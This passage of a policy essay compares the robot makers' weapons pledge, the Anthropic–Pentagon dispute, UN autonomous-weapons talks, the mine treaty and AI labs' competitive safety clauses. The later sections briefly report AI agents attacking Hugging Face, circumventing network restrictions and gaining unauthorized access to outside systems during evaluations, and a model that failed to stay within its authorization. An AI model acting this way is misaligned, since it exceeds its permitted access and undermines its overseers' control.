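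Buyers can also arm a signatory's product. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog carrying a rifle in a joint exercise with Cambodia. Press reports said it resembled a Unitree model, and Unitree said it did not sell to the military. The army may have bought the robot from a reseller. In that case Unitree kept its promise not to arm robots, but its review of customers did not cover the final buyer. If Unitree knowingly supplied the army for this purpose, it secretly broke the pledge. The pledge does not require signatories to open their sales records, so it gives outsiders no way to find out. Asimov's fictional company avoided this problem by leasing its robots.

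Newcomers are the remaining source of armed robots. By 1 December 2022, less than two months after the letter, Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) included a note about a Chinese company whose robot dog carried a machine gun and could be dropped from a drone. Foundation, an American company founded in 2024, builds humanoid robots and openly seeks military work for them. A pledge by existing companies cannot bind companies founded later, and it may even encourage them, because every established firm that turns down military orders leaves less competition for those orders.

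These cases are examples of substitution, where another supplier does what a complying actor refuses to do. An army that wants an armed robot needs only one willing manufacturer, so refusals by the others don't stop it from getting one. If five manufacturers could build the robot and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%. The army therefore has about a 67% chance of finding a supplier.

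The pledge can do more about the amateurs in the videos, who have neither an army's budget nor its engineers. Some will give up if the maker of the robot they want refuses to sell to them or help them. This is a total-effort problem, in which each manufacturer that screens its customers makes armed robots a little harder for amateurs to get, even if a few others do not screen theirs.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

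Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. In a 2026 dispute, it similarly refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, use its model Claude in two ways. The government was already using Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed and largely undisputed account of the events.

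US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to address.

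On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause added to every department contract for AI services. This made the department a withdrawer, because it had worked within Anthropic's limits for about two years and now openly rejected them. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either exclude the company as a "supply chain risk", a legal category meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or compel it to provide Claude under a law for goods essential to national defense. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as dangerous and the other as indispensable.

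Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, had written to Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

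### What the other suppliers accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. One of them, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had already agreed to provide its model for classified systems, according to a February 23 press report cited by Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) in a letter asking Hegseth for the contracts. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

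OpenAI says its agreement with the US Department of War prohibits mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, 2026). It claims the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But the contract language quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows "all lawful purposes", and according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, the limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control.

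That condition matters because, as Warren points out, no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. A department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it. OpenAI says the contract locks in the current rules. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) compares the contract's published language with 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and concludes that OpenAI's claim appears to be wrong.

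OpenAI can see more of what its customer is doing than Anthropic could. It runs the model on cloud servers with its own safety software, not on devices in the field such as a computer aboard a drone. It says this lets it check for itself that nobody crosses its limits. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its military usage policy. OpenAI's written limits are weaker, but it is better able to check that they are followed, though it can check only for what the contract forbids. Keeping the model off drones also does not stop an officer from using it to help choose targets.

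On May 1 the department announced further agreements, and Warren counts eight companies in all: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some provide models and others mainly computing infrastructure. The department described the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and did not publish the contracts. Warren asked whether all eight had the same terms, and whether any had received narrower language that the department had not offered Anthropic. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's refusal led to better terms for its rivals or only to more military work.

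### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the military, and Anthropic did not want it to. It is less clear whether the refusal prevented either of the two disputed uses. There is no public evidence that a rival's model now directs an autonomous weapon, or that Claude would have done so if Anthropic had agreed. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities* reports that, according to Pentagon officials, the disputed uses were already not permitted. If so, the department was demanding permission it did not plan to use. The new suppliers granted that permission and took over a large amount of ordinary work, but the disputed uses may not have happened anywhere.

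The delay was short. Fox News reported that Claude was the only commercial AI system approved for classified use when the dispute began, so the department could not replace it immediately, but it had other suppliers under contract within nine weeks. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported a government lawyer's statement that the department intended to finish removing Claude by September 30. Seven months is a long time in AI development, but the department still had the use of Claude while it moved to new suppliers.

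Refusal also made the technology more expensive, for the government as well as for Anthropic. Trade associations told the court that their members had to re-engineer products built on Claude to keep their military contracts. The substitutes were imperfect, and a refusal has more effect when the supplier offers something its rivals lack. In April, while the government was defending its ban in court, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills.

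Anthropic could have lost far more. The company feared losing between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars in total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the designation meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Most of the potential loss came from the punishment rather than the lost contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years.

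The government sanctioned Anthropic for keeping to its limits and defending them in public. Any other supplier that refuses now risks losing every customer that also works for the military, as well as the military itself, which may deter conditional compliers that might have refused alongside Anthropic. If several suppliers had refused together, the department would have found it harder to replace or punish them all. But a joint refusal would have needed every capable supplier, and xAI had agreed before the deadline.

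### The case for refusing anyway

Boston Dynamics defended the 2022 pledge mainly as a way to protect public trust. In RoboticsTomorrow's *Boston Dynamics and Others Pledge not to Weaponize Robots in Open Letter* (2022), the company said that a small number of people with homemade weapons had threatened trust in the whole technology. If so, a signatory's reputation depends partly on people who did not sign the pledge. A pledge can help customers tell a careful company from a careless one, but it cannot stop the careless one from frightening them. The signatories offered no evidence that the pledge helped customers in this way, and the dispute with Anthropic does not settle the matter, because Anthropic's business customers were reacting to a government threat.

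There is more evidence in favor of contracts. Anthropic's two limits were part of its terms for military users for about two years, during which the government gave the company a high security clearance and praised its product. A contract can therefore apply a safety norm to a customer who never joined a pledge. The norm lasts only as long as the customer accepts the terms, and a large customer can demand new ones. Contracts have a further weakness for robots, because someone who buys a used robot from its first owner usually hasn't agreed to any terms.

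The third defense of a pledge is that it can help bring about a law. The signatories admitted that their commitment was not enough and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse. In Robotics 24/7's *Major robotics vendor sign letter denouncing weaponizing general purpose robots*, a Boston Dynamics spokesperson said the group's strength in numbers might encourage policymakers to act. This is plausible, because a company that has already given up armed robots loses nothing if the law makes its competitors do the same. In 2023 Massachusetts legislators introduced a bill, with Boston Dynamics' support, to ban arming robots, with an exception for the military. Such a law could be used against the amateurs in the videos but would not apply to armies, whose weapons governments have discussed for years at the United Nations.

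Court rulings in the Anthropic dispute address the narrower question of how far a government may go against a supplier that refuses. On August 27 the district court in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court also noted that the department remains free to choose its AI vendor, so the ruling protects a company that refuses but doesn't prevent the department from replacing it with another vendor.

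On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case about a different supply-chain law. The department may keep removing Claude from its systems and may bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. But because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority found it reasonable to fear that the company might design the model to refuse tasks the department considered authorized. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds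 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The majority's reasoning could apply to robot makers too. The technical features that the six signatories promised to explore would restrain a buyer better than a contract, because the buyer could not simply ignore them. A military buyer might call them a hidden defect for the same reason. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials argued more broadly in an October 20 court filing that no company can keep a commitment to safety if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation.

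Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

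## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks for two more years, without promising that the result would be binding. Russia, the United States and Israel oppose a binding treaty, so governments that want one have to consider what it could achieve without them. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which many states adopted without the main military powers, are some evidence of what such a treaty could do.

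### What an autonomous weapon is

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Once activated, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. A drone whose operator picks every target is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. An anti-personnel mine, which explodes when somebody steps on it, works in a similar but cruder way.

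Nobody outside the armies knows how widely they use autonomous weapons, because footage of a strike does not show whether a person approved it. Armies are already deploying them in Ukraine, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. In August, however, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. Both claims can be true, since an autonomous weapon may attack only vehicles or radars.

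### How one state can block a text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, with the restrictions set out in separate protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. There is no protocol on autonomous weapons.

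The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if none of them objects. As the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) points out, any deal is therefore likely to contain only the minimum that all parties can accept.

The consensus rule also keeps the major military powers in the talks, because nobody can outvote them. A rule they have accepted is more likely to restrain the armies that matter most. But requiring consensus makes new rules rare. The parties added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, but they have not restricted another type of weapon since the mid-1990s. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying a report in The Guardian, slightly overstates this when it says the convention has produced no new weapons law in thirty years.

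Under Article 8 of the convention, as Stop Killer Robots notes, a majority of the parties, 65 or more, can have the UN Secretary-General convene a conference to negotiate a protocol. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft, enough to call a conference if they all supported one. But the convention requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same way that states adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus, so a majority can start negotiations but may not be able to adopt a protocol.

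### The Seventh Review Conference

A group of governmental experts produced the draft. The group met for thirty days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains "elements of an instrument", including a description of lethal autonomous weapons and a requirement for human judgement and control. The experts could agree on these partly because their mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding.

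Even so, the supporters gave up a good deal to get the agreement. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting that month, Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, the American and Russian delegations spent about fifteen hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check military targets chosen in advance by AI before a strike.

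Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the review conference, which opened on 16 November, to start negotiations on a treaty and finish them within a year. The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument instead. In October the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations, with nine abstentions, including China's. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

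Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that have at some time favoured a binding instrument. About 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press, and just over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. Press accounts disagree about France and Germany. The Guardian reports that they preferred a non-binding agreement, while IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the American broadcaster NPR, reports that they called for a strict timetable towards binding rules.

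Russia stopped the conference on its first morning by refusing to adopt the agenda. It objected to the role that observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, would play in the debate, and no other state backed its demand. Russia had given some warning in September. The United Nations transcript of an earlier session records that the Russian delegate accepted observers at the preparatory meeting only if they made no accusations against states, and said that this set no precedent. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept.

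The conference ended at about five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus within two years. The expert group will recommend its legal status. According to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*, the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the parties would decide at the end whether the text is binding, non-binding or a mixture. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. Another veto is also possible, because the consensus rule will still apply in 2028.

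### The arguments over a binding treaty

Opponents of a treaty point to existing law. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. The United States also prefers to apply existing law, through weapons testing and legal reviews.

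They also object that nobody has settled what a treaty would cover. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the newspaper Kommersant that Russia fears restrictions aimed at "killer robots" would also cover highly automated systems that armies already have. In Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*, he argues that states should agree on the subject and its limits before they set a date for signing anything. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that Israel, Russia and the United States also opposed the term "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in 2025. Russia objected that the term was subjective, and the United States that existing law did not contain it.

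The remaining objection is that a ban would bind only scrupulous states. Kozyulin compares it to the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which he considers a diplomatic success that changed little in practice. This objection is odd coming from Russia, because the states that predict a treaty would fail to bind everyone are largely the ones that intend not to be bound. But the prediction may be correct, and their neighbours still have to plan for what they will do.

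The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and helps victims of war, proposes banning only some autonomous weapons. Its proposal in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) would prohibit unpredictable ones and those that target people directly. States could keep the rest, within limits on their targets and on where, for how long and in what situations they operate.

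The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why existing law is not enough. A machine that attacks people would have to recognize a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could do so reliably. Objects can also be hard to classify. A tank is always a military target, but a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon finds it. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. The draft the experts were considering in August contained neither this limit nor a ban on targeting people.

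This is a good answer to the claim that existing law suffices. The law forbids killing a surrendering soldier, but it does not specify how reliably a machine must recognize one before an army may use it, so each army can set itself a lenient standard. The complaint about definitions is also weaker since September, when Russia and the United States joined the consensus on a description of the weapons. The ICRC's precedent, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, does not settle how much a treaty can achieve without the strongest armies. The convention's parties banned those lasers before they were widely used, when few armies depended on them, so armies had to give up little to comply.

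### Treaties among the willing

Supporters of the mine ban faced the same obstacle thirty years ago. In 1996 the parties to the convention tightened its protocol on mines but would not ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited any government that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa within a year and sign one. The negotiators met in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. When the United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, the other governments refused, and it withdrew. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids members to use, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It came into force once forty states had ratified it.

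Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the parties to the convention failed to agree on negotiations in 2006. More than a hundred states adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008. In 2011 the United States backed a weaker protocol under the older convention. That convention works by consensus, so states can block a text for being too weak as well as for being too strong. Supporters of the ban helped block the protocol because they feared it would make cluster munitions respectable again.

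The supporters gave up on universal membership when they left the convention, in exchange for a stricter rule. Russia, China, the United States, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither treaty. Some observers and former military officers now want states to prepare for the same step on autonomous weapons, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Russia would lose its veto in another forum, which helps explain why it told the September meeting that moving the subject to one would be counterproductive.

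### What the mine treaty changed

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Some fifty states once manufactured anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Egypt and Israel stopped producing them without joining the treaty. Open trade between governments nearly ended, because several other states outside the treaty also stopped exporting. The treaty was not the only cause, since the United States had suspended its exports in 1992, five years before the signing.

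So the substitution that weakened the robot makers' pledge was limited for mines. When most governments stopped selling them, the remaining producers did not take over their customers on a large scale. Mines are cheap, so replacing the lost supply would have earned little money, and it would have drawn considerable criticism. Armed groups still made their own mines from fertilizer, fuel and scrap as a substitute.

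In most years after 1999, only a handful of governments still laid new mines. Nearly all of them were outside the treaty, and Myanmar was the most persistent. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by the campaign for the ban, recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other abandoned explosives in 1999, and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. The number has since risen, to more than 6,000 in 2024, as fighting spread in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine and armed groups laid more homemade mines. These figures include explosives that the treaty does not cover, and clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed to the earlier fall. Still, the norm coincided with a large reduction in harm even though the three largest military powers had not joined it, and part of that reduction came from holdouts that changed their behaviour without signing.

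Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put much more strain on the Mine Ban Treaty. Russian forces laid mines on a huge scale, which did not violate the treaty because Russia had never joined. Ukraine had joined, but Human Rights Watch investigators found evidence that its forces had scattered banned mines around the town of Izium in 2022, which would make Ukraine a secret violator. The Ukrainian government promised to examine the reports. In November 2024 the United States, which had not joined either, agreed to supply Ukraine with more mines, although the treaty forbids members to acquire any.

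### The withdrawals of 2025

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably, and that their forces needed the freedom to use any weapon that might help defend the alliance's eastern flank. They promised to comply with humanitarian law. Two weeks later Finland, which shares a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, announced that it also planned to leave.

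The treaty lets a member leave on six months' notice, if it explains its reasons. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. All five are now free to make and lay anti-personnel mines. Polish and Lithuanian officials have spoken of producing them again. When Estonia's defence minister announced the plan to withdraw, he said his country had no intention at that point of developing, stockpiling or using them.

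Ukraine's position is less clear. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawing from the treaty in June 2025, but a member at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine then told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and other members objected.

The five countries left the mine ban treaty after Russia invaded a neighbour and they came to think they might be next. Russia had been outside the treaty from the start and had large stocks of mines when all five joined. Finland and Poland became full members as late as 2012, and Russia's refusal to sign did not drive them out in the following decade. The case therefore gives less support than it first seems to opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons, who would predict that countries give up a rule when a holdout uses the forbidden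 weapon.

It is also doubtful that Finland and the Baltic states would return to the treaty if Russia gave up its mines, as conditional compliers would. A minefield slows an invading army whether or not the invader has mines. These countries want mines because Russia's army is larger than theirs, so a Russian signature would reassure them less than a smaller Russian army on the border would. Verification can sustain cooperation in a stag hunt, but verifying Russian compliance would not have met their concern.

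The damage has so far remained local. About 160 states are still members of the mine ban treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia and chose to stay. The five states that left are still bound by the older convention's protocol on mines, as is Russia. It requires them to mark and fence many minefields and to avoid mines that detectors cannot find. Campaigners abandoned this weaker protocol as inadequate in 1996, but it now limits what the five states may do. The cluster munitions treaty has followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Lithuania left it in March 2025, the first member to do so, and no other had followed by the end of the year.

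### Why autonomous weapons may be harder

Members of the mine treaty could tolerate Russian mines for years because those mines did not make it much more of a military disadvantage to give up their own. Autonomous weapons may be different, because a drone with a human operator usually needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, while a drone that chooses its own target can continue without one. An army that keeps a person in control of every attack could therefore lose many of its drones to an opponent that jams them and relies on autonomous drones. That situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than the one with mines, and a state next to a well-armed country that had not joined a treaty on autonomous weapons would have reason to leave it much sooner.

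The strength of that pressure depends on what the treaty forbids. The ICRC's proposal would ban autonomous attacks on people but still let members use autonomous weapons against tanks, radars and missiles, which are among the most important targets for stopping an invasion. Its draft clause covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, almost the same words the Mine Ban Treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. Members would give up less than under a complete ban, but the loss would still matter to an army facing massed infantry under heavy jamming.

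A treaty that only some states join would also deprive holdouts of some suppliers, since members could not sell them the forbidden weapons. This would hurt a small army or armed group that buys its drones abroad more than Russia or the United States, which develop their own. The sales ban would be less effective than the mine treaty's if permitted and forbidden drones differ in their software, which a buyer can replace after delivery.

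## AI companies whose restraint depends on their rivals

Five European states left the mine ban because they feared a neighboring country's army. AI companies have a similar worry about each other, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both written it into their safety policies. OpenAI's policy allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Yet both companies slowed down in 2026 when no law or agreement required it.

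### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It names two dangerous levels of capability, High and Critical, and requires safeguards at each. Under the April 2025 version, if another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm the release and the lack of comparable safeguards, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

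OpenAI reasons that such a release makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards can prevent less of the harm. This holds for misuse, because someone refused by OpenAI's model can get the same instructions from another company's. The argument is much weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control, because a second uncontrolled model adds a danger of its own. The reasoning also fails when several companies use it at once. Each of five developers may be right that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk, even though the five changes together add a great deal.

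OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This stops it from undercutting the rival, but it also lets the least careful company set the minimum for the rest, as in a weakest-link problem. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the hardest may be confirming what the rival has done. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI now says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Until that changes, it will rarely be able to prove that a rival's safeguards are worse.

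Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, except in extreme emergencies. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic will not pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

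Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe as a result. Chris Painter of METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign. He warned that without a fixed threshold that forces a halt, danger can grow gradually without ever triggering an alarm.

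Anthropic did this openly, so it withdrew from its own pledge rather than secretly violating it. But if every company adopted Anthropic's new condition, evenly matched companies in a race would never pause, because none of them would have a significant lead. Only a company far ahead would have to stop, and it is under the least pressure to cut corners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his latest proposals.

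### Slowing down without an agreement

OpenAI's pauses followed an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of its AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company halted for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links this pause to a series of such incidents.

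Later that month Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The company wanted to protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy, and to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues in the meantime, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. The company has moved dozens of technical staff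 to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others.

Neither company stopped releasing models altogether. Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released a new model minutes after that. On 9 November Anthropic released its most powerful models yet, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but made Mythos available only to vetted organizations. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," as quoted by Freedom Bunker. Anthropic has since put further frontier releases on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse.

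### What a simple race model leaves out

If AI development were a simple prisoner's dilemma, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic should have slowed down alone, unless something had changed the payoffs.

Accidents are the most obvious possible explanation for a company's restraint. Developers have smaller accidents during development and learn from them how far they can trust their systems, whereas the usual race models include only one disaster, at the end, when the winner's system fails. A model that strays from its assigned task can also harm its developer's systems and customers, so a company gains less by releasing it early. This explanation fits OpenAI well, since it paused soon after particular incidents and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after a failed test.

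It fits Anthropic less well. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause of the delay. Earlier incidents may still have changed the company's thinking. Anthropic disclosed in its investor prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

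Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait. Whoever steals a model's weights gets the product without paying for the research, so better security protects the company's property as well as the public. The prospectus, published in late October, described the postponement as a step against theft. Alignment work is harder to explain by commercial interest, though customers also prefer a model that does what they ask.

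Some critics deny that Anthropic showed any restraint. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a post that accuses the company of missing its schedule by six weeks and passing this off as moral restraint. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic would have been ready in November. But a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks lawsuits, so Anthropic is less likely to have invented its reason entirely.

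Liability could have a wider effect. When an agent breaks into someone's computers, there is an identifiable victim who can sue, whereas nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. The risk of being sued gives both companies a reason to be careful, but neither has said that fear of lawsuits led it to pause.

The US government had also shown that it might act if AI companies did not. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Companies that have faced such restrictions may prefer to decide for themselves when to delay a release.

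Amodei's own explanation is that a reputation for care attracts the best staff, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from an interested party, and recruits may name the reasons they think Anthropic wants to hear.

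Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. The rise is poor evidence that investors reward delay, because they already knew of a postponement from the prospectus.

A company loses less by holding back when it is ahead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Anthropic is winning the race. If he is right, Anthropic's delay is consistent even with its weakened policy. Anthropic also slowed down after its main rival had paused, as a conditional complier would. But Google did not slow down and has released four models since mid-October. So Anthropic did not wait for every rival to slow down, though it might not have been willing to slow down first.

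### From an essay to an accord

Amodei (2026) tried to turn separate acts of restraint into a common policy. His essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed three steps, each requiring more parties to agree. The first is to invite in outside evaluators, which a company can do by itself. The second is to set common standards and limits on the pace of development, which requires rival companies and democratic governments to cooperate. The third is a global arrangement, which also requires China's cooperation.

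He favoured checkpoints rather than an open-ended halt. As NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains, a developer whose model reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further. The time gained would be worthwhile only if companies used it to improve their safeguards.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others to do the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match the commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said companies should police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. Karpf objected that an industry racing for market share should not set its own pace.

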